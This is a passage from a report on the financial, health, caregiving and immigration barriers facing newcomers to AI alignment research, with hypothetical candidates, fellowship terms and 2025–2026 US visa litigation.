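| Rents an apartment and supports a child | $6,000 | 4 months | 25% |

The table probably understates the advantage of wealthy parents. A person whose family would rescue her can spend all her savings, but someone whose relatives depend on her has to keep a reserve. If the third person reserves half of her savings, her runway drops to four months and her chance to 25%. She would also still have to pay her debts and support her relatives during an unpaid program like ARENA.

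She could also keep her job and apply from there. Suppose this leaves her less time for research, so her chance in each round falls from 25% to 10%. Entering six rounds over two years would give her a 47% chance of getting in, which is slightly better than quitting with eight months of savings and much better than quitting with four. People with little money may therefore be right to stay employed, but it takes them far longer to get in than equally able people who can afford to stop working.

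### What the research itself costs

The computing power needed for many alignment experiments depends largely on the size of the model. Each parameter, one of the numbers a model learns in training, typically takes up two bytes of memory. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes just to run, which a good gaming graphics card can hold. A model with 70 billion needs 140 gigabytes and several data-center chips. Training takes much more memory because the computer also has to store how each parameter is changing. A common method uses about 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 gigabytes for the smaller model.

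A beginner can start without paying. BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Small Grants for the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* suggests that participants in its project course begin with experiments small enough for the free graphics processor on Google Colab, a service for running code on Google's computers. The top fellowships provide much larger computing budgets. Anthropic's fellows have about $15,000 a month, almost as much as their pay, and MATS offers up to $16,000 a month on its technical tracks. Fellows may spend less than these limits, but the budgets suggest that they can attempt experiments a self-funded researcher can't.

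Researchers who study commercial models usually pay the company for each token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. For example, a test that collects ten 2,000-token answers to each of 1,000 questions uses 20 million tokens, which costs $200 at $10 per million. Tests of agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, can cost far more. If each attempt takes a million tokens, 500 attempts cost $5,000 at the same price. A researcher who finds a mistake afterward has to pay again. Collecting a quarter as many answers saves money but roughly doubles the random error in the results.

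Outside researchers cannot buy every kind of access to AI models. AI companies keep the parameters of most of their leading models private, so outsiders cannot trace the computations inside them. Companies also sometimes limit a new model to selected organizations at first. A researcher working alone may then be unable to check whether a problem she found in an older model also occurs in the newest one. Nobody appears to have measured how many projects these restrictions have prevented.

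Researchers can still do good work under these restrictions. Anthropic expects its own fellows to rely mainly on openly available models and public paid services, and over 80% of fellows in earlier cohorts produced papers. The restrictions matter most for people who want to test the newest systems for dangerous abilities or flaws in their safeguards.

Some useful projects need neither a budget nor special access. A newcomer can work on mathematical theory, look for errors in a published benchmark, reanalyze data that other researchers have released, or repeat an experiment on a small model. SPAR's *Advice for applying* calls replicating a paper a solid start for technical applicants. Theory needs the least equipment, but it can take a lot of time. Wentworth warned that researchers with their own approach must put a lot of effort into explaining it before funders will pay for it. A reviewer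 can judge a replication much faster than a new approach.

### What fellowships and transition grants leave unpaid

Paid fellowships solve the money problem for the people they admit, and some have low formal requirements. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* tells students that they can apply for the January 2027 cohort without a PhD, previous machine learning experience or published papers. But Anthropic's own page lists research projects and open-source contributions among the marks of a strong candidate, and both take free time.

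Transition grants can help earlier, but usually not at the very beginning. BlueDot wants to see "concrete recent action" before it will pay for a full-time transition, and recipients are not allowed to keep even a part-time job. The engineer therefore has to build that record in the evenings and then resign. BlueDot also considers professional achievements and work in similar fields, which helps her more than it helps Carl, the history graduate.

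Coefficient Giving's program covers more of the early period. It pays for independent study, unpaid internships and degrees, and aims to decide on applications within six weeks, according to *Career development and transition funding*. When BlueDot began helping to evaluate applications in May 2026, Coefficient Giving kept the final decisions. Alexandra Souly used a grant to leave her job as a software engineer at Microsoft and take a master's degree in machine learning at University College London. She now works at the UK's AI Security Institute. BlueDot's own transition grants generally do not cover a master's or a PhD, so a newcomer who needs a degree would do better to apply to Coefficient Giving.

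Souly's case is one of four that Coefficient Giving chose to present, and most of the recipients had strong credentials before they applied. Bryce Cai had co-founded a startup backed by Y Combinator, a well-known investor, and Robi Rahman was finishing a master's at Harvard. The grant mainly saved Cai time. He estimated that his move would have taken several months longer without it.

BlueDot will pay people who could make the move without its money, as long as the money improves their plans. Coefficient Giving prefers applicants who cannot find enough funding elsewhere, which takes some account of need, but neither funder sets out to help the poorest applicants. A funder could defend paying people who don't strictly need the money, since a good researcher who starts six months sooner does six months more work. It could also argue that asking about family wealth is intrusive and that the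 answers are slow to check.

The runway example suggests that need matters even to a funder who cares only about results. A grant that covers eight more months raises the chance of success from 25% to 58% for a candidate with a 4-month runway, but only from 82% to 90% for one with a 24-month runway. If the two are equally able, the grant does about four times as much good for the candidate with the shorter runway. A funder could learn most of what it needs by asking applicants how long they could work without the grant, although some would have an incentive to understate it.

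BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants* come closest to paying for the first piece of evidence. They offer up to $20,000, which can cover the recipient's time and living costs while she explores a direction or begins a project. The application takes about 15 minutes, and decisions take five days on average. BlueDot favors people who have taken its courses or are active in the community, so it would help the engineer to take the free course first. BlueDot doesn't publish rejection rates for these grants or its larger ones.

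BlueDot Impact's rapid grants program has grown quickly. When *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* appeared, the maximum grant had just risen to $10,000. BlueDot has since made 1,359 grants worth $4.3 million, an average of about $3,200 each. MATS pays its fellows $40 an hour, and at that rate the engineer's 255 to 490 hours of preparation would cost $10,200 to $19,600. A $10,000 grant would cover 250 of those hours, and the average grant would cover only 79.

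Part-time research under a mentor is probably the largest step that still goes unpaid, although in 2025 SPAR was looking into ways to pay participants. Getting a place also takes free time, since SPAR recommends that technical applicants work through ARENA's material and do some independent research before they apply. In autumn 2025, SPAR accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. People who applied to more projects may also have been stronger candidates, but SPAR evaluates each application separately, so extra applications should help anyone with the time to write them.

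Kairos could afford to pay participants. If 260 people each worked 130 hours in a round, paying them $40 an hour would cost about $1.35 million, and Kairos has $50 million, although it also has other programs to pay for. It might reasonably prefer to spend the money on more mentors and places, and wages would attract some applicants with little interest in alignment. A cheaper option would be to pay only participants who say they would otherwise have to turn down a place or cut their hours.

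## Health, disability and caring duties

Illness, disability and caring for relatives reduce the time a person has for research, even if they have plenty of savings, and can make it impossible to move to Berkeley or London. Alignment work may also damage the health of people who get in. That is a separate problem that needs different remedies, and there is more evidence about it because surveys of the field mostly reach people who are already involved.

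### Lost hours and gaps in a record

Small losses of working time can add up to long delays. Many people in AI safety come from the effective altruism (EA) movement. A post on its forum, *Survey to promote EA mental health*, cites research on workers in general, which found that those with depression lost an average of 5.6 productive hours a week to ill health, compared with 1.5 for those without depression.

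Suppose the 27-year-old engineer, who studies for eight hours a week around her job, has depression. To keep up at work, she uses her own time to make up the extra 4.1 hours she loses each week, about a tenth of a normal working week. That leaves 3.9 hours a week for study, which roughly doubles the time she needs for her 255 to 490 hours of preparation, from 32–61 weeks to 65–126 weeks.

Many illnesses also come in episodes. Someone who is well for three months and ill for two may drop out of a course halfway or leave a paper unfinished, and reviewers see only the gap in her application. She can explain it, but then she has to tell them about her health without knowing how they will react.

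Reviewers also tend to look at what an applicant has produced, regardless of what it took. A commenter on the essay *Your disability does not make you less of an effective altruist* compared this to giving more praise to a person who turns $100 into $500 than to one who turns $5 into $100, although the second has multiplied their money by twenty and the first only by five. Likewise, an applicant who wrote one good paper in ten usable hours a week may be more able than one who wrote two while working full-time, but reviewers can't tell from a list of publications how many hours each applicant had.

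Nobody appears to have counted the disabled people in alignment research or among its applicants. Brewer and colleagues (2025) describe inequity and discrimination against disabled people in UK science, engineering and medicine more broadly in *Towards a fully inclusive environment for disabled people in STEMM*. They ask funders and universities to recognize the barriers to entering research, staying in it and progressing, and to train managers about them. Many alignment fellowships operate outside universities, so they may lack a university's disability office and established procedures.

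### Programs with fixed hours and dates

Full-time fellowships make these difficulties worse because they compress the work into a few months. A two-week relapse takes up about 2% of a two-year job but about 17% of a twelve-week fellowship. It may also come just before the fellow has to present results or ask a mentor to support an extension.

MATS can reduce its 40-hour week to 20 hours, case by case, for "exceptionally strong candidates with significant concurrent responsibilities". It also halves their stipend, to $800 a week. A programmer whose chronic fatigue limits her to 20 good hours of research a week would apparently have to be a stronger candidate than many of the people MATS accepts full-time to get a half-time place. She would then have 240 hours to complete a project instead of 480.

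Nadia has even fewer options if she is neither American nor British. MATS brings foreign fellows to Berkeley on J-1 visas, which do not allow part-time participation. Its London office accepts part-time fellows but offers no visa support. She would probably have to work remotely, which depends mainly on whether her mentor agrees. MATS says many mentors are open to it, especially when family or other obligations make it hard to attend, and it sometimes lets people arrive late or leave early. Its FAQ doesn't mention adjustments for disability.

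Other programs also leave much to individual negotiation. Anthropic requires fellows to be available full-time for four months, but accepts remote fellows within the US, UK and Canada. A repost of its listing invites people who cannot commit to the whole period to apply anyway and explain their constraints. OpenAI also lets fellows participate remotely in its program, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track*, a governance program, sometimes makes adjustments for senior candidates "with exceptional profiles".

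Deciding on adjustments case by case lets a program respond to needs that no rule anticipated. It also favors people who are confident enough to ask and whose applications are strong enough to give them bargaining power. A candidate who rules herself out after reading "40 hours per week" never asks for an adjustment. Programs could reach more of these candidates by listing adjustments they have made before and by letting applicants request one after receiving an offer, when the request can no longer affect the decision.

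### Health insurance

Many Americans get health insurance through their employer, so leaving a job to study can mean losing coverage. Former employees can often keep the plan for a limited time, but they may have to pay the full premium. Someone who needs regular medication or therapy can't safely go without coverage.

In the earlier runway example, a candidate with $24,000 in savings who spent $2,000 a month had a 58% chance of a paid place. If insurance and treatment cost her another $1,000 a month, her savings would last 8 months instead of 12, and her chance would fall to 44%. BlueDot's full-time transition grants would replace her income, but she would have to give up her job and, with it, her employer's health insurance.

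A fellowship may not provide health insurance either. MATS describes its stipend as a private grant for independent research, which suggests that fellows are not its employees, and its FAQ doesn't mention health insurance. Anthropic gives fellows access to benefits that vary by country, but its listing doesn't specify them. People with serious health conditions need these details before they resign from their jobs, and they may also need to find a new doctor if they move abroad for three months.

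Jennings and Grossmann (2023) found in *2023 EA Mental Health and Productivity Survey Results* that 90% of respondents would be less likely to use a treatment or other form of support if it cost over $100 a month. Only 26% felt they were getting the support they needed. The respondents were about 187 people in the EA movement, many recruited through circles interested in mental health, so the figures don't represent alignment researchers.

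### Caring for children and relatives

Parents and other carers may be unable to spend twelve weeks in another city. A fellowship that pays for a room and meals covers most of what a single 23-year-old needs, but a single parent would have to bring her child and find childcare there, or leave the child with someone else. MATS's FAQ has no information about childcare or housing for families.

Carers also have trouble with the steps before a fellowship. A full-time employee who looks after a toddler every evening may not have eight spare hours a week, and the time she does find is often broken into short periods. She can watch a lecture in half an hour, but debugging an experiment usually takes longer without interruption. The unpaid courses abroad are even harder for her, because she would have to pay for care while earning nothing.

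Having a baby during the application period can make a candidate miss a whole round. Anthropic advertises generous parental leave and flexible hours to its permanent staff but does not promise either in its fellowship listing, and a few months' leave would use up most of a four-month placement. The simplest solution would be to let a parent defer an accepted place without applying again. At MATS, deferring by one round would delay the parent by about four months but spare them from facing the same severe competition twice.

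No alignment program appears to report how many of its applicants or fellows have children or look after relatives, so it is unknown whether carers apply and get rejected, turn down offers, or never apply.

### Strain among people already in the field

The most recent survey of people in the field comes from 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. Luisa Rodriguez and Spencer Greenberg, whose team ran the survey, discussed the results in a June 2026 interview. The respondents worked on existential risks such as AI, animal welfare, and building the effective altruism movement. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, and Greenberg gave no response rate in his summary.

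Of these respondents, 68% had trouble switching off from work, 60% reported impostor syndrome (the fear of being less capable than others believe), and 59% had experienced some burnout. The typical respondent picked six psychological difficulties from a list, and 52% of respondents said these difficulties at least moderately hurt their effectiveness. In addition, 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Few appeared to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

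With so few respondents, random error alone could move the burnout figure by 9 to 12 percentage points in either direction. People who find the work difficult may also have been more willing to answer, although those who had already left because of the difficulty are presumably missing. The survey is good evidence that many people in these fields feel strained, but it can't be used to estimate a rate for technical alignment researchers.

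In the survey by Jennings and Grossmann, over a quarter of respondents had, or suspected they had, a depressive disorder, and similar shares reported an anxiety disorder or ADHD. On average, respondents worked 14.9 fewer hours a week than they had planned. Some of that gap is probably ordinary optimism, but about two-thirds of respondents attributed most of their lost hours to mental well-being or other internal causes. Jennings and Grossmann warn that the sample was skewed toward people who were struggling, so they draw no conclusions about the whole movement. *EA Mental Health Survey* (NunoSempere, 2019), an earlier survey of 303 effective altruists, also cautions against taking its point estimates at face value.

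Research on other academics suggests that insecure jobs are part of the problem. Among European economics faculty, Macchi and colleagues found symptoms of moderate to severe depression or anxiety in 42.9% of those outside the tenure system, 31.4% of those working toward tenure and 9.6% of those who had it. Insecurity may cause the symptoms, but people who have them may also be less likely to get tenure, and tenured staff are usually older. If insecurity is a cause, fellows who must find a new position every few months are at some risk even if they never worry about AI.

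Harmful work can also add to the effects of existing illness. The University of Bristol's *Do no harm* reports that UK academics who study mental health had burnout scores similar to or higher than those of some frontline clinicians. Two-thirds of respondents had personal experience of a mental health condition, and they tended to have higher scores. Mental health research is distressing in its own way, so the finding may not apply to alignment. But it suggests that a demanding workplace can cause people to leave when their health had already made it hardest for them to enter the field.

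### The 2022 dispute over alignment culture

In November 2022, a student who had taken alignment seriously for about a year announced on LessWrong that they were leaving Stanford to work on it. In the post, *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken*, the student claimed that the community had a burnout problem because people kept hearing that they had a fixed level of ability and should do something else if it was too low. The student thought nobody could judge a researcher's potential after a year, and urged people to make "bigger bets" and stop collecting credentials.

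One commenter said that someone who believes AI will probably destroy the world may feel that every day off is a betrayal. If she also believes she isn't good enough to help, she can neither rest nor feel useful, which the commenter thought could end in a breakdown. In 2026, Greenberg made the milder point that people may compete for admiration by working the hardest. Rodriguez added that some people delay having children, or decide against it, because the next few years could be the most important of their careers.

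Several replies defended telling people they might not be suited to the work. A former researcher wished they had given up earlier and was happier in a relaxed, well-paid machine learning job. They thought encouraging too many people would make more people suffer. They wanted more career advice written for the reader's own benefit, because existing advice was also meant to serve the wider effective altruism project. Another person compared alignment to medicine, which filters people at every stage because bad work does harm. They said alignment had few institutions to do this, so people had to filter themselves to some extent.

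Others thought the warnings put off too many people. One commenter had studied mathematics and computer science for about two hours a day for almost seven months when a senior person at a 2015 workshop told them they were probably not smart enough for alignment. Two years later, the senior person admitted to being wrong. The commenter still advised people to try many things, fail fast and feel free to do something else if they didn't enjoy the work.

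The advice to test one's fit is sensible, but the test may be long and risky. A commenter who had discussed the question with researchers suggested trying alignment for a month to see if it feels good, but thought that judging someone's research takes one to two years. A person can therefore learn in a month whether she likes the work, but probably not whether she is good at it. A healthy Stanford student can try for longer, and can probably find a good job if it goes badly. A longer test is much more dangerous for someone who would lose her insurance or whose illness gets worse under stress.

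Readers have also supported people who leave. One newcomer had worried about getting established too slowly. After reading *I'm leaving AI alignment*, a researcher's account of quitting, they replied that they planned to take their time and commit only if they seemed suited to the work and could stay for years. Comments like these can't show how common the pressure is, since people who left in poor health may have stopped reading the forums.

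### Flexible hours, remote work and AI assistants

Letting people work the same number of hours over a longer period would help with several of these problems. Nadia could do the standard 480 hours in 24 weeks at 20 hours a week. At MATS's rate of $40 an hour, her stipend would still total $19,200, although the program would have to pay for 12 more weeks of housing if she attended in person. A mentor who meets fellows for an hour a week would spend 24 hours on her instead of 12, which is a real drawback when mentors are scarce. She would also spend half of her program without her original cohort. MATS already has experience with longer placements through its extensions.

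Remote work lets people keep their doctors, carers and adapted homes because they don't have to move. It also helps some people who can't get a visa. The essay *Improving EA Communication Surrounding Disability* argues that the EA movement is often more inclusive than society at large for people with many kinds of disability, partly because it offers remote work. But remote fellows miss the daily contact with researchers that MATS considers a core part of its program, and missing it may make it harder to find their next job.

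AI assistants can draft text, summarize papers and write code, which could save a tired or disabled researcher some energy. In *AI, Binary Thinking, and Disability*, a writer who has been ill for 30 years argues that nobody has the right to restrict the tools disabled people use to get by. But healthy researchers use AI assistants too, so an ill candidate catches up only if the assistants help her more than they help her competitors.

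MATS forbids applicants to use language models for any part of the application unless a test or form explicitly allows it, and may disqualify anyone who breaks this rule. The rule helps reviewers judge an applicant's own reasoning, but as published, it makes no exception for people who use a model because of a disability. Giving these applicants an extra week to write their answers might meet their needs without weakening the test.

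No alignment program appears to have published an evaluation of any of these three remedies. Economists have run randomized trials of working from home in ordinary companies, but fellows are learning a new profession and may lose more by being away from colleagues. MATS could begin by comparing mentor evaluations and later jobs for remote, part-time and full-time in-person fellows, but the groups would differ in other ways because MATS reserves half-time places for exceptional candidates. A fairer test would offer a longer part-time place to a random half of the accepted fellows who want one, and compare how the two halves do.

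## Citizenship, visas and distance from the hubs

Most alignment organizations are in the San Francisco Bay Area or London, and most of the world's people need a visa to work in either place. A would-be researcher in Southeast Asia described this problem on LessWrong when estimates put the field at about 300 people. The writer had studied physics, mathematics and computer science, had founded a virtual reality company that failed, and held what they called a particularly weak passport, one that allows visa-free entry to few countries. They thought better grades or international competitions would have helped them get a US visitor visa, but as a student they had no idea they would want one.

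The surest route they could see was to take a master's degree, use it to get residency in a country such as Canada, and travel to Berkeley from there. They expected this to take two to three years. They also considered seeking a US work visa through a San Francisco startup, moving to London, or earning enough money to satisfy immigration officials. All of these would take time away from research, so they planned to work from home for the foreseeable future.

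The newcomer most feared losing informal contact. They wrote that people outside the right offices see only finished arguments that others have already discussed and cleaned up, and that nobody challenges their whole research plan over lunch. They guessed that failing to solve this problem within five years would cut their potential impact by at least half. That is one person's estimate, but the legal obstacles are easier to check.

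### Getting into a fellowship

Three more hypothetical candidates are equally able and have similar master's degrees in computer science. Megan is a US citizen. Arjun is Indian and has just graduated from a US university. Wanjiku is Kenyan, lives in Nairobi and earned her degree there.

Anthropic's fellowship is closed to Wanjiku. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic required fellows to have the right to work full-time in the US, the UK or Canada, and to be in that country during the program. It told applicants it could not sponsor visas for fellows. Arjun qualifies for as long as his student visa lets him work. Under long-standing rules for optional practical training (OPT), foreign graduates of US universities can work for a year in a field related to their degree. Graduates in science and engineering can apply for two more years.

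Anthropic sponsors visas for permanent staff and employs an immigration lawyer to help with them. Wanjiku could therefore get a permanent job there but not the four-month trial that often leads to one, so she would have to persuade the company to hire her outright. MATS arranges visas for an even shorter placement, though a company may reasonably hesitate to do so for four months.

MATS uses J-1 exchange visitor visas for Berkeley. To get one, Wanjiku has to convince a US consular officer that she will go home afterward. By law, the officer must assume she won't until she shows otherwise. The usual evidence is a permanent job, a house and a family, and a single graduate who has just quit her job to enter a field based in Berkeley has little of it. The winter schedule also leaves her only seven to eleven weeks between offer and start for the paperwork and the interview.

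| Program | Megan, US citizen | Arjun, Indian with a US degree | Wanjiku, Kenyan in Nairobi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows | Eligible | Eligible while his student work permission lasts | Not eligible without a work visa from elsewhere |
| MATS, Berkeley | No visa needed | Needs a J-1 or suitable student work permission | Needs a J-1 |
| MATS, London | Must arrange her own permission | Must arrange his own permission | Must arrange her own permission |
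| ARENA, London | Usually needs only an online travel permit | Needs a visa; ARENA covers the cost | Needs a visa; ARENA covers the cost |
| SPAR, remote | No visa needed | No visa needed | No visa needed |

ARENA's offer to cover visa costs removes an expense but can't prevent a refusal.

Foreign students enrolled at US universities can also do internships for course credit. In August 2026 the government told universities to allow this only when every student in the degree has to do such training, which would have excluded elective internships. A judge suspended that guidance on November 17 while the case continues, according to Jackson Lewis' *F-1 Student Visa Rules* (2026). A day earlier, another judge had struck down a rule that would have admitted students and exchange visitors for no more than four years at a time. They would have had to apply for extensions to stay longer, according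 to National Law Review's *Court Vacates DHS Rule Setting Fixed Admission Periods* (2026). The rule would hardly have affected twelve-week fellows, but many doctorates take more than four years, so it would have made a PhD, one of the main ways into alignment research, less secure for foreigners.

### From a fellowship to a job in the United States

Megan can accept any job, leave it, or live on a grant. Arjun and Wanjiku will usually need an employer to sponsor them for an H-1B, a temporary visa for jobs that require a degree. Companies compete for 85,000 new H-1Bs a year, including 20,000 reserved for people with advanced degrees from US universities. Demand exceeds this cap, so the government holds a lottery. Employers register their candidates in March, and successful candidates can start work in October. In 2026 the government began to weight the lottery toward better-paid jobs.

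Arjun's three years of OPT give him about three attempts at the H-1B lottery. If each had a 35% chance, roughly the overall rate in spring 2025, his chance of winning at least once would be 1 − 0.65³, or 73%. A foreign classmate with a degree outside science and engineering would have one year, one attempt and a 35% chance. Both figures are probably too high for junior researchers because the lottery is weighted toward higher wages.

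OPT also limits what Arjun can do while he waits. He can spend no more than 90 days of the first year without qualifying work, so even large savings would not let him spend a year studying. Unpaid work for an organization can count in that year. For the two-year extension he needs a paid job and an employer who signs a training plan, which rules out the independent, grant-funded research that John Wentworth described. The runway calculations earlier in this report therefore apply to Megan but only partly to Arjun.

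Wanjiku's difficulty is timing. The winter 2027 MATS program ends in mid-April, just after the March H-1B registration. If a company wanted to hire her then, the next registration would be in March 2028 and she could start that October, almost 18 months after her fellowship. A twelve-month MATS extension would cover only part of the gap. Some J-1 exchange visitors also have to spend two years in their home country before they can hold an H-1B, depending on their funding, country and field. She should find out whether this applies to her before she accepts a J-1.

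Nonprofits may be able to hire a foreign researcher sooner than companies can. The annual cap on H-1B visas does not apply to universities or nonprofit research organizations, which can file a petition at any time of year. An alignment nonprofit may qualify for this exemption if research is its main activity, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are companies and have to enter the visa lottery.

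The O-1 visa, for people of "extraordinary ability", also has no cap. Without a major international award, a scientist must normally meet at least three of eight criteria, including published research, reviewing other people's work, press coverage and a high salary. Fellowship reviewers look for much of the same evidence, so someone with a thin record is at a disadvantage in both applications. A first-author paper can help Wanjiku get both an offer and the visa she needs to accept it.

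### The $100,000 fee

In September 2025 President Trump's proclamation *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025) added $100,000 to the cost of hiring an H-1B worker from outside the United States, for an initial twelve months. Employers had previously paid between $2,000 and $5,000 in filing fees, according to *California schools back off from hiring foreign teachers over visa fee uncertainty* (Davies and Mochernak, 2026).

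AIP's *Visa and immigration policy* reports that in October 2025 US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that decides these applications, confirmed that the fee did not cover people already in the country who were renewing an H-1B or changing to one. An employer would therefore have owed $100,000 for Wanjiku in Nairobi but nothing extra for Arjun, as long as he stayed in the US until USCIS approved his change of status. Universities and nonprofit research organizations also had to pay, although they are exempt from the cap. Wanjiku might also avoid the fee if she first came to the US for MATS and an employer could sponsor her while she was there.

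Judges have disagreed about whether the $100,000 H-1B visa fee is legal. In December 2025 a federal court in Washington upheld it. In June 2026 a Massachusetts judge called it an unlawful tax and struck it down nationwide. On July 24 an appeals court refused to let the government keep charging the fee during its appeal, according to National Law Review's *First Circuit Denies Government’s Request to Stay Decision* (2026). Trump still extended the fee in September, to September 21, 2027. On September 30 a California judge barred the agencies from enforcing it unless they go through the formal process for making rules. The government appealed on October 9, and its lawyers said the dispute could reach the Supreme Court, according to Financial Express' *$100K H-1B visa fee battle escalates as Trump administration fights court rejection* (2026).

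At the end of November 2026, employers did not have to pay the $100,000 H-1B fee. But National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026) warns that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees USCIS, intends to collect it if the courts allow it. This uncertainty alone can deter employers. Davies and Mochernak report that California schools remain hesitant to recruit teachers abroad, even with the fee blocked. AI companies have more money than schools, but a small alignment nonprofit could easily be just as hesitant.

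A proposed replacement would affect Arjun too. DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes a $103,265 fee for every petition subject to the cap, including those for people with advanced US degrees. DHS had not made the rule final by the autumn. By law, immigration fees can recover the cost of processing applications. DHS argues that these costs include immigration work at other departments, such as Justice and State, and AIP expects opponents to challenge that reading in court.

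The new fee would not apply to employers that are exempt from the cap. If the new fee took effect while the $100,000 fee stayed blocked, a nonprofit research organization could hire Arjun for a few thousand dollars in fees, while a company would owe more than $100,000. A large AI company could afford that for a candidate it badly wanted, but it might not pay that much for a junior researcher whose only evidence of ability was one fellowship project.

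Employers may also have to pay higher salaries. The Department of Labor sets minimum wages for sponsored workers at four levels of seniority. In March 2026 it proposed to raise the lowest from the 17th to the 34th percentile of local wages in the occupation, and the highest from the 67th to the 88th. The department says it wants to stop employers from using foreign workers to undercut Americans. A final version was under review in November and could differ from these figures (Hindustan Times, *H-1B, green card applicants may face potential wage hikes*, 2026). Technology companies push up wages in the Bay Area, so less well-funded employers there could struggle to meet the new minimums. Universities and nonprofit research organizations would have some protection because the government calculates their wage levels separately.

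### Entry bans

Some candidates can't even use the routes open to Wanjiku. By December 2025, the Trump administration had fully or partly banned citizens of 39 countries from entering the United States, along with people traveling on Palestinian Authority documents. The bans covered Tanzania and Nigeria, but not Kenya or India. Tanzanians and Nigerians could no longer get new student or exchange visas. If Wanjiku had a Tanzanian passport, she could not attend MATS in Berkeley, however strong her record.

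For researchers from these countries who already lived in the US, USCIS stopped processing immigration applications indefinitely, which could leave a graduate without the work permit that Arjun relies on. A Rhode Island judge ruled the freeze unlawful on June 5, according to Law360's *Judge Slams Gov't For 'Pretextual' Immigration Filing Pause*. But other applicants were still in court in October, when they asked for a judgment to be enforced in a separate California class action. *USCIS Freeze Rulings Put Focus On Individual Delay Claims* (Hepsen, 2026) gives a hearing date of January 22, 2027.

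### Permanent residence

A green card, which grants permanent residence, would give Arjun and Wanjiku most of the freedom Megan has. They could change jobs, take a research grant or start an organization without an employer's sponsorship. Until 2026, people already in the US on a temporary visa commonly applied for a green card from inside the country, a process called adjustment of status.

In May 2026 USCIS announced that green card applicants "must return to their home country to apply, except in extraordinary circumstances", in a statement reprinted in News India Times' *U.S. Citizenship And Immigration Services Will Grant 'Adjustment Of Status' Only In Extraordinary Circumstances* (2026). The agency's instructions to its officers, *Adjustment of Status is a Matter of Discretion and Administrative Grace* (2026), are milder. They call approval from inside the country extraordinary but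 still tell officers to decide each case on all its facts. They also note that holders of "dual intent" visas, such as the H-1B, may apply for permanent residence while keeping their status, though holding such a visa is not enough to earn approval. The J-1 is not a dual-intent visa, so a fellow on a J-1 who tried to go directly from MATS to a green card would be in a weaker position than a colleague on an H-1B.

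DHS told reporters within days that the memo was "not a blanket policy change" and that applicants who bring an economic benefit could probably continue as before. Barnes & Thornburg's *USCIS Changes, And Changes Again, Its Approach To Adjustments Of Status* (2026) reports that more than a month later, lawyers had seen few changes in decisions, although officers were asking about the memo in interviews. A researcher therefore does not necessarily have to leave the country to apply, but she does face more risk than before.

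Immigrant families, unions and other groups sued over the memo on October 5. According to AILA's *New Lawsuit Challenges Administration Policies Threatening Green Card Applicants with Family Separation*, they are also challenging an August policy that lets officers reject an application without first asking for missing evidence. That policy probably hurts applicants without a good lawyer the most. People who apply from abroad may also wait longer than usual, because consulates have delayed interviews while officers take new training, according to Pabian Law (2026).

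Arjun's main obstacle is much older than these policies. People born in any one country can normally receive only about 7% of employment-based green cards each year. So many Indians apply that those in the usual categories for graduates wait more than a decade, while Kenyans generally wait far less. While he waits, Arjun depends on an employer that is willing and allowed to sponsor him. Financial Express reports that the Labor Department recently suspended eight companies, including Microsoft, from a key step in the green card process during an investigation. Their foreign employees can lose time through no fault of their own.

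### Going to Britain instead

In Britain, where someone went to university can matter more than their citizenship. The High Potential Individual visa lets recent graduates of certain foreign universities work in the UK for two years, or three with a doctorate, without a job offer. The government chooses the universities from international rankings. If Arjun or Megan went to a listed university, either can move to London, take any research job and meet Anthropic's requirement for fellows there.

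Wanjiku can't get this visa because her Nairobi degree does not qualify. When the visa opened in 2022, the list of eligible universities included none in Africa, South Asia or Latin America, although the government has since lengthened it. A famous university may influence fellowship reviewers, but they can still choose someone who studied elsewhere, while visa officials must refuse anyone whose degree is not from a listed university.

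Two other visas are open to all three. The Global Talent visa requires no employer, but most applicants need a recognized body to endorse them as a leader or potential leader in their field. The Skilled Worker visa requires an approved employer and a minimum salary, which the government raised to £41,700 for most new applicants in July 2025. Applicants for either visa must also pay for access to the National Health Service before they arrive. At the 2025 rate of £1,035 a year, three years cost £3,105 on top of the application fee. An employer may pay this, but people who move without a job must pay it themselves.

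### Working from Nairobi

Wanjiku can do much of the early training online, and MATS might accept her as a remote fellow. An organization abroad can also hire her without a visa, either as a contractor or through a company that employs people locally on its behalf.

Grants also last longer in a cheaper city. Suppose Wanjiku can live on $800 a month in Nairobi and Megan needs $2,000 in the United States. BlueDot's largest rapid grant, $20,000, would cover 25 months for Wanjiku and 10 for Megan. A funder that wants the most months of research for its money therefore has a reason to support people where they already live. Computing costs about the same in dollars everywhere, so Wanjiku has no such advantage there, and she will find it much harder than Megan to save dollars from a local salary.

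For a researcher working remotely from Nairobi, a 9 a.m. meeting in Berkeley starts at 7 or 8 p.m., depending on the season. A mentor in London, which is only two or three hours behind Nairobi, would suit her better. She may also be unable to do some of the most sensitive work at AI companies, since employers have security reasons to keep unreleased models on their own premises and equipment.

Regional groups let beginners study with other people and get advice without a foreign visa. The ILINA Program in Nairobi supports Africans who work on AI safety, including its legal and policy questions. AI Safety South Africa is based in Cape Town, and there are similar groups in Buenos Aires and Singapore. Few of these groups are near an employer with many alignment jobs.

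Nobody appears to have compiled figures on how many people the regional groups train and how many of them later do paid research, so no one can tell how far the groups replace relocation. The figures would also need to include where alumni work. If a center in Nairobi trained 20 researchers and 15 of them found work only after moving to London, it would have helped those 15 people, but their jobs would still have required a move. The groups could ask former participants a year later whether they do paid research, where they live, and whether visa problems stopped them from taking an offer.

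### Whether distance protects independent thinking

The researcher in Southeast Asia also suggested, half in jest, that living far from the hubs can help someone avoid information cascades, in which people adopt a view because others hold it and each new convert makes it look better supported. If 50 researchers in Berkeley favor an approach because three respected colleagues do, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the judgment of those three. Someone outside that group might pursue an idea it had dismissed too early.

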